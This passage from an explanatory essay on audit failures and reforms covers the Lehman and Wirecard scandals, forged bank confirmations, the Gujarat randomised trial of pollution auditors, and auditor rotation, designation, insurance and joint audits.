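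Neither case went to trial. Ernst & Young paid investors $99 million in a class settlement, which Kaplan approved after a hearing in April 2014, and a year later it paid $10 million to settle with New York. Fortune's *Ernst & Young settles with N.Y. for $10 million over Lehman auditing* (2015) reports that the state had originally sought $150 million in fees, plus damages. The firm pointed out that there had been "no findings of wrongdoing," according to Accounting Today's *Ernst & Young Will Pay $10 Million to End N.Y. Lehman Suit*. Some investors had opted out of the class settlement to sue on their own. In *Fifty-Ninth Street Investors LLC et al v. Ernst & Young LLP*, Kaplan (2015) dismissed one such suit on the ground of loss causation, the requirement that investors show the misstatement itself caused their losses.

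### Rules against principles

Accountants had argued since Enron about whether standards should consist of detailed rules or broad principles. An auditor can check a rule such as "cash must cover 98% of the bonds" in minutes, and a second auditor will get the same answer. But managers also know the exact threshold and can design a deal that falls just outside it. A principle such as "report a deal as a loan if it is one in substance" is harder to get around, but the auditor has to judge what the substance is and defend that judgement to a client who disagrees.

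Repo 105 is good evidence for principles-based accounting standards. Under the international standards, a company that must buy its bonds back at a fixed price has kept the risks and rewards of owning them, so it reports a loan however much collateral it hands over. Lehman's extra 3% of collateral would not have let it report a sale. There is also experimental evidence from Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis, who found that experienced finance executives classifying a lease were less likely to choose the flattering treatment when the standard was less precise.

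However, American companies were already subject to a principle of fair presentation, and this didn't stop Lehman from using Repo 105 for seven years. The principle was also hard to enforce afterwards. Valukas expected Ernst & Young to argue that many of the auditing standards it had supposedly broken gave only general guidance, which would have left a court to choose between expert witnesses. The law firm Constantine Cannon (2015) reported that no other law enforcement authority had brought a case over Lehman's collapse by the time New York settled in April 2015.

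Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley found support for both sides when they surveyed 253 auditors about 515 attempts by clients to manage their earnings. Managers tended to restructure transactions to fit precise standards and to stretch their estimates under vague ones, and auditors tended to allow both. Precise standards therefore seem to change how managers manipulate earnings more than they prevent manipulation.

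How easily a firm can get around a rule also depends on what the rule measures. The old collateral test for whether a repo counted as a sale depended on the size of the haircut, a percentage that Lehman could change at little cost. The Financial Accounting Standards Board removed that test in 2011, so the treatment now depends mainly on whether the bank promises to buy back the same or nearly the same bonds. Auditors can still check this, but it is much harder to design around, because a bank that drops the promise may not get its bonds back.

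### One day in ninety

The 2011 change dealt with loans disguised as sales, but a bank can also shrink its balance sheet at the end of a quarter by repaying debts and borrowing again a few days later. WorldCom's staff could predict what auditors would test, and the last day of a quarter is even easier to predict because the date is known years ahead.

Other banks took advantage of quarter-end reporting without using Repo 105. In April 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* used New York Fed data to show that 18 large banks had cut one kind of short-term borrowing at the end of each of the previous five quarters, by an average of 42% from its peak in the quarter. Benjamin Munyan, in a 2015 paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, found that banks from outside the United States withdrew about $170 billion from one part of the American repo market at each quarter-end. Many of their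 home regulators calculated leverage from quarter-end figures, whereas American regulators relied more on averages. The difference between foreign and American banks is the best evidence that the measurement date itself causes the cuts, since a general lull in business at quarter-end should have affected American banks as much.

Reporting quarterly averages makes the manoeuvre much less useful. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has net assets of $350 billion for 80 days and $300 billion for the last ten. Its leverage is 12 at quarter-end but 13.8 when calculated from its average net assets of $344 billion. To report an average of 12, it would have to keep net assets at $300 billion all quarter, which would actually reduce its leverage.

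The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, called this kind of window-dressing unacceptable in 2018. The next year it decided that banks should publish leverage ratios based on daily averages of their repos and similar deals alongside the quarter-end figures. The SEC had proposed in 2010 that companies disclose their average and maximum short-term borrowing during each quarter, but it never adopted the rule. A small manufacturer that closes its books once a month can fairly object to the cost of such disclosure, but the objection is weak for a large bank. Lehman Brothers already produced daily reports for its managers, one of which showed gross assets of $769 billion, $135 billion above the quarter-end target.

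The SEC wanted firms to disclose their maximum borrowing as well as the average, because an average can obscure a dangerous peak. An average also doesn't correct for loans misclassified as sales. Lehman often had around $25 billion of Repo 105 deals outstanding in the middle of a quarter, and a daily average calculated under its own accounting policy would have left out that borrowing too.

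## Wirecard: false confirmations of missing money

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, reported €1.9 billion of cash that apparently never existed, whereas Lehman's quarter-end cash was real but gone within days. In 2018 Wirecard's stock market value exceeded Deutsche Bank's. In June 2020 the company admitted that the money, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later.

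Ernst & Young (EY) Germany had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. EY's files contained letters from outside Wirecard confirming the balances. Such letters are normally among the best evidence an auditor can get.

### Profits that went to a trustee

When a shopper pays by card, a licensed firm called an acquirer collects the money and passes it to the shop, less a fee. Wirecard did this work itself in Europe. In countries where it had no licence, it claimed to send shops to three partner companies (Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines), which supposedly processed the payments and shared the fees with Wirecard.

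Suppose a shop pays €4 in fees on a €100 sale and the partner keeps €1.50. Wirecard would report revenue of €4 and a cost of €1.50, and the partner would owe it the other €2.50. Most of that money never went to Wirecard's own bank accounts. It supposedly went to a trustee in Singapore, who held it as security for Wirecard's promise to cover the partners' losses, for example when a shopper got a refund and the shop couldn't repay it.

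KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned, shows how much depended on the trustee. Between 2016 and 2018, the partners paid €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own banking subsidiary, and KPMG could check this against bank statements. They supposedly paid the trustee about €1 billion, but KPMG saw no bank statements for those payments.

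Wirecard's bookkeepers didn't record the individual payments to the trustee either. Each quarter the trustee sent a letter stating the total, and the bookkeepers raised the balance in the ledger to match. EY then checked the ledger against the trustee's letters. KPMG found no discrepancies between the two, but this proved very little, because the bookkeepers had copied the figures from the letters.

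The partner business was also far more profitable than the rest of Wirecard. According to internal documents published by the *Financial Times*, the three partners produced about half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Al Alam alone earned Wirecard €173 million on €4.2 billion of payments, or 4.1%. Wirecard earned about €132 million, or 0.2%, on the other €58 billion or so that it processed that year. A gap this large needed much better evidence than a quarterly letter, even though gambling sites and other risky merchants pay higher fees.

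### One trustee, two answers

EY came close to the truth in 2016. A *Financial Times* story carried by The Irish Times reconstructs the events from documents and from testimony at the Munich trial. In February and March EY wrote to the trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services, asking it to confirm balances that Wirecard's accounts listed at about €150 million. Citadelle's director, Shan Rajaratnam, replied in writing that at the end of 2015 the firm had held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries".

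On 29 March EY asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter". Stephan von Erffa, the head of accounting, answered that the trustee had meant only "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would surely receive a second confirmation, since Citadelle worked on these things "in two departments". Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors they didn't know what "direct cash" meant.

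EY's confirmation procedure had worked, because an outside party had given it a truthful answer that contradicted Wirecard. EY then asked Wirecard to explain the contradiction, which gave the company a chance to get the answer changed. EY could have asked OCBC, the Singapore bank where Citadelle supposedly kept the money. The Irish Times reports that critics have faulted EY for not requesting documents directly from the bank.

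Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai and is now the prosecution's chief witness, told the court that in later years he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations himself. Citadelle received the forgeries and sent them on to EY. The letters therefore came from the right sender, but a Wirecard executive had written them. The Singapore police charged Rajaratnam with 14 counts of falsifying documents.

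### Insiders and reporters

Pav Gill, a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, learned in 2018 that colleagues in the regional finance department were suspected of faking contracts. He helped start an internal investigation, and an outside law firm found evidence supporting the suspicions. But Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, became involved in overseeing the inquiry, and Gill left under pressure later that year. He took copies of internal emails, and his mother contacted journalists.

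On 30 January 2019 Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma of the *Financial Times* began reporting on the documents, which showed backdated contracts and "round-tripping", in which a company sends money out and brings it back disguised as payment for a sale. Palma also went to the Philippines to look for Wirecard's business partners. She found a retired seaman and his family living at the address of one partner. Another, PayEasy, shared its premises with a bus company.

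That October the newspaper published a spreadsheet naming 34 clients whose payments supposedly went through Al Alam. Its reporters had tried to contact them all. Fifteen said they had never heard of Al Alam, and eight had shut down before the payments listed for them in the spreadsheet. Wirecard replied that the names were only labels for groups of clients, each covering hundreds of real merchants. KPMG later asked for a list matching the labels to real companies in 2016 to 2018 and never got one. KPMG's own research suggested that seven of the eight had closed or stopped doing significant business.

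The reporters had, in effect, carried out their own external confirmations. They had no right to see Wirecard's books, and shops could ignore their questions. But neither Wirecard nor its trustee had chosen whom the reporters asked, so nobody had prepared the answers.

Outsiders could also have asked why Wirecard needed to borrow. In 2019 it raised €900 million from an investment arranged by the Japanese group SoftBank and another €500 million by selling bonds, while reporting large cash balances. Wirecard could answer that the trust money was tied up as security, but then it was doubtful that the money counted as cash, as KPMG also objected. Under IFRS, money counts as cash only if the company can use it at any time without penalty. If Wirecard withdrew too much, it would have had to provide other security, and in 2016 it would also have needed the partners' consent.

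### How the supervisor responded

Wirecard's shares fell sharply after the first articles in 2019. On 18 February BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, its first such ban for a single company. BaFin argued that the volatility threatened confidence in the market. Munich prosecutors had also told it about an alleged plot against the company, a claim that came from Wirecard itself.

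In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, Palma and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the two reporters in September 2020, more than two months after Wirecard collapsed.

In February 2019, BaFin asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body that examined listed companies' accounts, to look at Wirecard's latest half-year report. Under the German system, FREP examined accounts first, and BaFin could take over only if a company refused to cooperate or BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

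After the collapse, the European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to find out what had gone wrong. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that FREP had the chance to examine Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 and 2017 but missed the warnings in the international press. BaFin did not ask it to examine them either. When the two bodies did look at Wirecard in 2019, they did not cover the partner business until October, although the press had raised serious allegations about it early that year.

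Poor communication made this worse. BaFin's accounting team did not know about some relevant articles, even ones that had moved the share price. BaFin and FREP also disagreed about which of them should handle suspected fraud, and confidentiality rules limited what they could tell each other. Yet ESMA considered both bodies adequately staffed, which suggests that more accountants would not have solved the problem.

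The review also raised doubts about BaFin's independence. Members of its market-abuse team, which gathered information about risks at listed companies, had traded in Wirecard securities. BaFin didn't know what shares its employees held. It also reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin, but thought the arrangement increased the risk of such influence.

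This review covered only the supervision of financial reports, not the short-selling ban or the complaint against the reporters. ESMA had issued a favourable opinion on the ban in 2019, so it would have been awkward for it to judge the ban anyway. By imposing the ban, BaFin signalled to investors, intentionally or not, that it saw Wirecard's critics as the more urgent danger. The ban also discouraged the people with the strongest financial reason to check the company's claims.

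### What KPMG asked for

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the allegations. KPMG had to go further than an ordinary audit and trace chains of transactions back to their source, so it planned to follow the card payments from the shops to the trust accounts.

For 2016 to 2018, KPMG asked for records of individual card payments, the partners' contracts with the shops, and bank statements or confirmations for the trust accounts. It got none of them. The partners didn't provide the data. Citadelle had ended its relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and, according to Wirecard, no longer answered requests.

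KPMG did receive the partners' own statements and screenshots of payment volumes from quarterly meetings with them. Wirecard had said it kept no formal minutes of these meetings before 2018, but on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report, EY supplied minutes for 2016 and 2017. Almost every document KPMG received was an electronic copy that it couldn't authenticate.

Wirecard's own controls were weak. Its staff compared the partners' statements with data on the partners' systems, and reportedly tolerated differences of up to 5%. KPMG saw no evidence that anyone had checked whether Citadelle, or the lawyer who replaced it, was reliable before trusting them with so much money. The management board did not pass the resolution appointing the lawyer until 20 February 2020, about three months after he had taken over.

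KPMG did get one set of data, more than 200 million records of payments in December 2019. The totals differed from the partners' statements by no more than 0.017%, and KPMG had so far found no reason to significantly doubt that the records were authentic. But a close match proves little if the same people could have invented both sets of figures. KPMG planned to ask the shops about a sample of the payments, which would have been a much better test.

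KPMG could not determine whether the revenues from 2016 to 2018 existed. According to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, EY saw a draft of the report the day before publication and warned Wirecard that, on paper, KPMG had been unable to account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit.

Wirecard (2020) nevertheless told investors on 28 April that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. The NZ Herald quoted the chief executive, Markus Braun, as telling reporters that there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances". The shares still fell by about a quarter that day.

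Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and claimed that the partner revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit. In effect, the company was relying on EY's past approval to respond to an investigation into whether that approval was justified.

### Two banks in Manila

After Citadelle left, Mark Tolentino, a Manila lawyer, became the trustee. The money supposedly moved from OCBC to two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. KPMG received copies of statements for four accounts, though its report does not name the banks or trustees. The statements showed an opening deposit of €1,000 and a second payment on 16 December 2019 for each account, and none of them mentioned Wirecard.

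KPMG's staff visited the banks in March 2020, and a branch employee at one told them that the bank held the money for Wirecard. Later that month EY received confirmations in both banks' names, which identified Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG still wanted replies from the central departments that normally handled such requests, but it hadn't received them by the time it finished. Wirecard's side blamed the pandemic.

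In June EY contacted the banks' head offices, which said the confirmations were false. EY had also asked Wirecard to prove that it controlled the money by moving €440 million to Germany, but the transfer never arrived.

On 18 June Wirecard announced that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion. Braun resigned the next day, and Marsalek fled. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer, and they traced some of the false paperwork to junior employees. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money appeared to have entered the country's financial system.

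The table follows the main evidence for the cash.

| Date | Evidence | Who produced it | Had the bank's head office answered the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Letter denying that the trustee held any Wirecard money | Citadelle's director | No |
| March 2016 | Message confirming €150 million | Citadelle, on the day Wirecard promised a new answer | No |
| Later years | Statements and confirmations for the Singapore accounts | Bellenhaus, by his own testimony | No |
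| March 2020 | Confirmations for the Philippine accounts | Unclear, but the banks disowned them | No |
| June 2020 | Replies that the confirmations were false | The banks' head offices | Yes |

### EY's defence

EY said after the collapse that Wirecard was a sophisticated fraud involving people in several countries and institutions, and that even a very thorough audit might not uncover such a conspiracy. On the Singapore accounts, it cited the country's bank secrecy laws and said it had been legally required to rely on the trustee, according to The Irish Times.

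The secrecy argument explains why OCBC might have refused to answer a letter from EY alone. But Singapore's banking law allows a bank to disclose information if its customer agrees in writing. EY could have asked Citadelle, the trustee, for that consent and refused to approve the accounts until OCBC replied. A refusal by Citadelle would itself have been a serious warning.

Martin Wambach, an auditor who investigated EY's work for a German parliamentary inquiry, also found that the firm had missed signs of fraud and relied too heavily on what Wirecard's managers told it. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that an EY employee had warned EY four years earlier about possible fraud by Wirecard managers and an attempt to bribe an auditor in India.

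A hypothetical example shows how little assurance the trustee's letters gave. Suppose 1,000 companies report money in such trust accounts; 950 have it and 50 have made it up. Fifteen of the 50 have recruited their trustee, who will confirm whatever they ask. The other trustees are honest and confirm only money they hold. Auditors would then receive confirmations for 965 companies, 15 of them fraudulent, so a confirmation lowers the risk of fraud from 5% to 1.6%.

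A second or even a twentieth letter from the same trustee leaves the risk at 1.6%, because the same 15 trustees will lie again. A reply from the bank's head office is much more useful. If only one of the 50 frauds could arrange a false reply from there, the risk falls to one in 951, or about 0.1%.

The contradictory answers of 2016 should have made EY much more suspicious. Suppose an honest trustee mistakenly denies holding a client's money once in 1,000 cases, while a trustee recruited into a fraud accidentally denies it once in 50. Among the 965 companies, we would expect 0.95 denials from honest trustees and 0.3 from recruited ones. An auditor who receives a denial followed by a confirmation should therefore put the chance of fraud at 0.3/1.25, or 24%. The exact number depends on the assumptions, but no plausible assumptions would justify accepting the client's explanation without investigating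 further.

EY's defence is stronger for early 2020, when somebody had apparently corrupted employees at the banks and even a visit to a branch produced a false answer. But EY had approved years of accounts before that without a reply from OCBC, and the fraud Bellenhaus described in Singapore needed only a cooperative trustee and forged documents.

### Penalties, lawsuits and the trial

Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits of Wirecard and its bank for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of "public-interest entities", such as listed companies and banks, though the firm could keep its existing clients. Another seven auditors gave up their licences, which ended the proceedings against them. The decision was open to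 appeal.

The regulator could not legally name the firm, but The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) identified it as EY. The newspaper also reported that the regulator made no formal finding on whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. The distinction mattered greatly for lawsuits because German law at the time capped an auditor's liability to its client at €4 million for negligence in audits of listed companies but set no cap for intentional breaches. Investors who were not the auditor's clients generally had to prove at least reckless and unethical conduct. A 2021 law raised the cap to €16 million for ordinary negligence and removed it for gross negligence. It also ended FREP's role and gave BaFin stronger powers to investigate accounts.

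Thousands of investors have sued EY. A Munich court had hoped to settle common questions in a single model case, but another Munich ruling in February 2025 excluded the claims against the auditor. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the exclusion in October 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). Schebitz's *Wirecard* (2026) explains that such claims fall outside the old law on model cases. The court did not decide whether EY owes investors anything. *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling and want to resume the individual suits that had been on hold. Even so, about 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

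The criminal trial of Braun, Bellenhaus and von Erffa began in Munich in December 2022. Bellenhaus has confirmed the main points of the charges. Braun denies guilt. He maintains that the partner business was real and that Marsalek and others stole its profits without his knowledge.

In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed and no evidence of the theft Braun describes. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that the judges called Braun's theory speculation. They also warned the defendants that the court could confiscate their gains, nearly €39 million in Braun's case, if it convicts them.

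These statements suggest how the judges see the evidence, but they are not a verdict. The court plans to deliver its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026). Before then, the prosecutors will ask for sentences, and Braun wants to speak for a whole day in his own defence, as Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

### Parmalat, Satyam and today's rules

Auditors had already seen two cases of forged bank evidence. In December 2003, Bank of America disowned a letter stating that a Cayman Islands subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, held about €3.95 billion at the bank. Parmalat's staff had copied the bank's letterhead from a genuine document and put the forgery through a fax machine to make it look authentic. The auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian firm, had reportedly let its confirmation request to the bank go through Parmalat's mail.

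In January 2009 Ramalinga Raju, the chairman of the Indian software company Satyam, confessed that about $1 billion of its reported cash did not exist. The SEC found that the auditors, Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had let Satyam's managers handle both the confirmation requests to the banks and the replies. Some banks had also replied directly to the auditors, reporting much lower balances than Satyam's figures. As at Wirecard, the auditors had truthful evidence in their files and did not pursue it properly.

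Keeping the client out of the correspondence would probably have exposed the frauds at Parmalat and Satyam. It would not have been enough at Wirecard, because the auditor, EY, received its letters from a trustee who passed on forgeries. EY needed to question whether the trustee was the right person to ask.

The PCAOB's current confirmation standard, *AS 2310*, covers some of this for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Auditors must send their requests to someone who knows the facts and take account of any information that casts doubt on that person's objectivity. If a reply seems unreliable, they must look for other evidence. Many auditors now send requests through an electronic service that connects them with banks. They must check that the service guards against interception and alteration, and that the client can't override those safeguards.

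The international standards are looser. Under ISA 505, auditors must choose an appropriate party and keep control of the requests, but ISA 330 requires them only to consider whether to use confirmations.

Even the American rule doesn't specify what to do about a trustee. An auditor might argue that the trustee is the outside party whose confirmation the rule requires. A safer rule would require auditors to obtain evidence from the bank where the trustee keeps the money, through the bank's head office. If secrecy laws blocked this, the company would have to arrange the necessary consent or move the money to a bank that could answer.

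## Pollution audits in Gujarat: a trial of who pays the auditor

Wirecard chose EY, paid its fees and could have replaced it. Most companies have the same power over their auditors, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the client. It's hard to tell from company records how much this affects audits, because companies that pick strict auditors probably differ from those that pick lenient ones. An honest company has less reason to mind a strict auditor, and its accounts would be more accurate whoever examined them. Researchers also rarely learn the true figures unless the company collapses.

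Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hire auditors to measure their pollution, which creates the same conflict of interest. But researchers there could assign the auditors at random and then measure the pollution again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

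### The old system and the new one

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. The rules required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

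A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The 240 control plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, usually about ten days later, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew how likely these "backchecks" were but not where they would happen.

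In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants, which let the researchers compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

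### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant that includes soot, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Auditors reported that 7% of the plants were above the limit, but 59% were above it in the backchecks.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit and the backchecks didn't, which suggests false reporting. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet, the backchecks would have clustered there too. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the backchecks found. This makes sense if the auditors were inventing numbers, because an auditor who hasn't taken a sample can't know that a plant is unusually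 clean, and a reading just below the limit is unlikely to attract attention.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of backcheck readings at control plants were within the limits, but the auditors reported about 85% of their own readings as compliant. So about 29% of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance.

### More truthful audits, and somewhat less pollution

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 31 points. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, but the researchers still found a fall of 19 points after adjusting for the kinds of plants that were missing. Some false reporting continued. For particulate matter, 39% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

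Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to call a reading compliant under the new one. The new system therefore changed how firms behaved and did not just attract better ones.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that is a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. But the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. When Duflo and her co-authors capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank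 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, but the evidence that audits became more truthful is much stronger than the evidence on how far pollution fell. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%, but that figure is less precise than it seems.

Almost all of the improvement from honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants probably responded because they had more reason to fear the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when pollution was just above the limit.

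### Which change mattered?

The trial can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors, because the researchers introduced several changes together. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would choose lenient ones, even if a central pool paid the fees. An assigned auditor who faced no backchecks could collect the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant.

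Some evidence hints at which parts of the new system mattered. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its previous trend. This suggests that the bonus mattered, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing and something else may have changed then. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after a recent backcheck there, so the threat of re-measurement may have improved accuracy by itself. The old system already had the three-year limit on serving the same plant, and that hadn't kept auditors honest.

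Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials have any choice, and plants now pay a fixed price. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines and still list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's duties. The trial has also influenced writing outside environmental policy, such as Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which cites it in describing a simulation with AI auditors.

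Pollution readings are easier to check than some of the figures in a financial audit, because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. The regulator can then pay the first team according to how close its reading came to the second. Someone could check a bank balance in much the same way, and a backcheck at the bank's head office would have exposed Wirecard. But a second auditor valuing one of Enron's ten-year gas contracts could only have made another forecast, and nobody would have known for years which forecast was better, so paying the first auditor to match the second would have rewarded guessing what the second auditor thought.

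Financial auditors also need much longer to learn a client's business, so Duflo and her co-authors suggest assigning them for more than a year at a time. They add that the effects in Gujarat might fade over a longer period if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

### Making companies change auditors

Rotation is the most familiar remedy in financial auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, mentions that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit firms to rotate the lead partner on each client. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The European Union has required listed companies to change firms since 2016, usually after ten years.

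A new audit firm has no past approvals to defend. KPMG had only just replaced Andersen when it rejected WorldCom's excuse for its false entries. But a new firm knows the client least well. Italy began requiring listed companies to change audit firms every nine years long before the rest of Europe, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found that reported earnings there were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. Companies could also get around the rule. Parmalat changed its main auditor in 1999, but Grant Thornton went on auditing the Cayman Islands subsidiary that later claimed to have the imaginary €3.95 billion.

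South Korea required companies to change auditors every six years, but large frauds continued, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System After New External Audit Act*. The country then had its regulator choose some companies' auditors.

### Letting a regulator choose

Korea has tried several ways of choosing auditors. Until 1984 the accountants' professional body assigned an auditor to every company, but critics thought this gave auditors no reason to improve. Companies could then choose their own auditors, and critics blamed competition between auditors for poor work. Since 1991 the regulator has designated auditors for companies it considers risky, such as those with heavy debts or past accounting problems.

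Researchers disagree about whether this worked. Many measure discretionary accruals, the part of profit that cash and normal business don't explain, as a rough sign of how far managers have stretched their estimates. Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found lower discretionary accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their own. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, reproduced that result, but it disappeared when they also compared each designated company with itself in other years. They found that designated auditors worked fewer hours.

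Bae and his co-authors argue that the regulator picked problem companies, where an independent auditor should make the most difference, so their study should have found any benefit. This isn't fully convincing, since a company often gets a designated auditor because it is in trouble, and its accounts may look worse that year whoever audits them. The designated auditors also had some reason to please their clients, because designation usually lasted only a year or two and about half of the companies kept the same auditor afterwards.

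In 2019 Korea extended auditor designation to ordinary listed companies, which now choose their own auditors for six years and then have the regulator choose for three. *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, by Kim and Kim, associates the rule with better reporting. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of the rule's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average and improved only where the previous auditor had served for at least six years.

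The Korean Accounting Association found signs of improvement in the year before designation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. The affected companies' discretionary accruals fell from 0.016 in 2018 to zero in 2019. Auditors may have become more careful because they knew another firm would soon review their work. Companies say this proves that replacing the auditor is enough and that the regulator needn't choose the new one.

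The Korean evidence is too mixed to show that outside appointment of auditors works by itself. Korea changed who chose the auditor without adding random re-measurement or pay for accuracy, so this result fits the reasoning behind the Gujarat trial. The policy is still widespread. Asia Business Daily's *FSS Issues Advance Notification of Auditor Designations to 1,230 Companies* reports that the regulator gave that many companies advance notice of designated auditors for 2026.

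### Insurers and second auditors

The accounting professor Joshua Ronen suggests in *A proposed corporate governance reform* (2006) that companies buy insurance that compensates investors for losses from misstatements. The insurer would hire the auditor, since it would lose money if the accounts were false. The company would publish its coverage and premium.

Suppose an insurer covers investors for up to $500 million and sees a 1% chance of paying the full amount, an expected loss of $5 million. If an extra $1 million of audit work halves that risk, the insurer gains an expected $1.5 million by paying for it. Investors could also learn from the premiums. If two similar companies buy the same cover and one pays three times as much, its insurer probably trusts its accounts less.

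However, the size of the policy limits the insurer's incentive, and no insurer would have covered losses as large as those of Enron's investors. After a fraud, an insurer would also have a reason to argue that the accounts weren't false. *Can Insurance Solve The Auditing Dilemma?* (PropertyCasualty360, 2002), which supports the scheme, concedes that managers might become too cautious but expects a good balance in the long run. The case for the scheme is still almost entirely theoretical.

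Joint audits are a simpler approach. France has long required listed groups to appoint two audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's share and sign a single opinion. If each firm would miss a fraud 20% of the time and both examined everything independently, they would both miss it only 4% of the time. But if they divide the work and don't review each other's share carefully, only one of them may look at the false account. Even if both look at it, a good forgery could fool them both.

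Jere Francis and colleagues found that French companies audited by two of the largest audit firms showed fewer signs of inflated profits than companies audited by one or none of them. All of these companies had two auditors, so the comparison doesn't show that two are better than one. Denmark provides a more direct test because it stopped requiring joint audits in 2005. Cédric Lesage and colleagues found that joint audits there had cost more without clearly improving quality.

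### Reputation and liability

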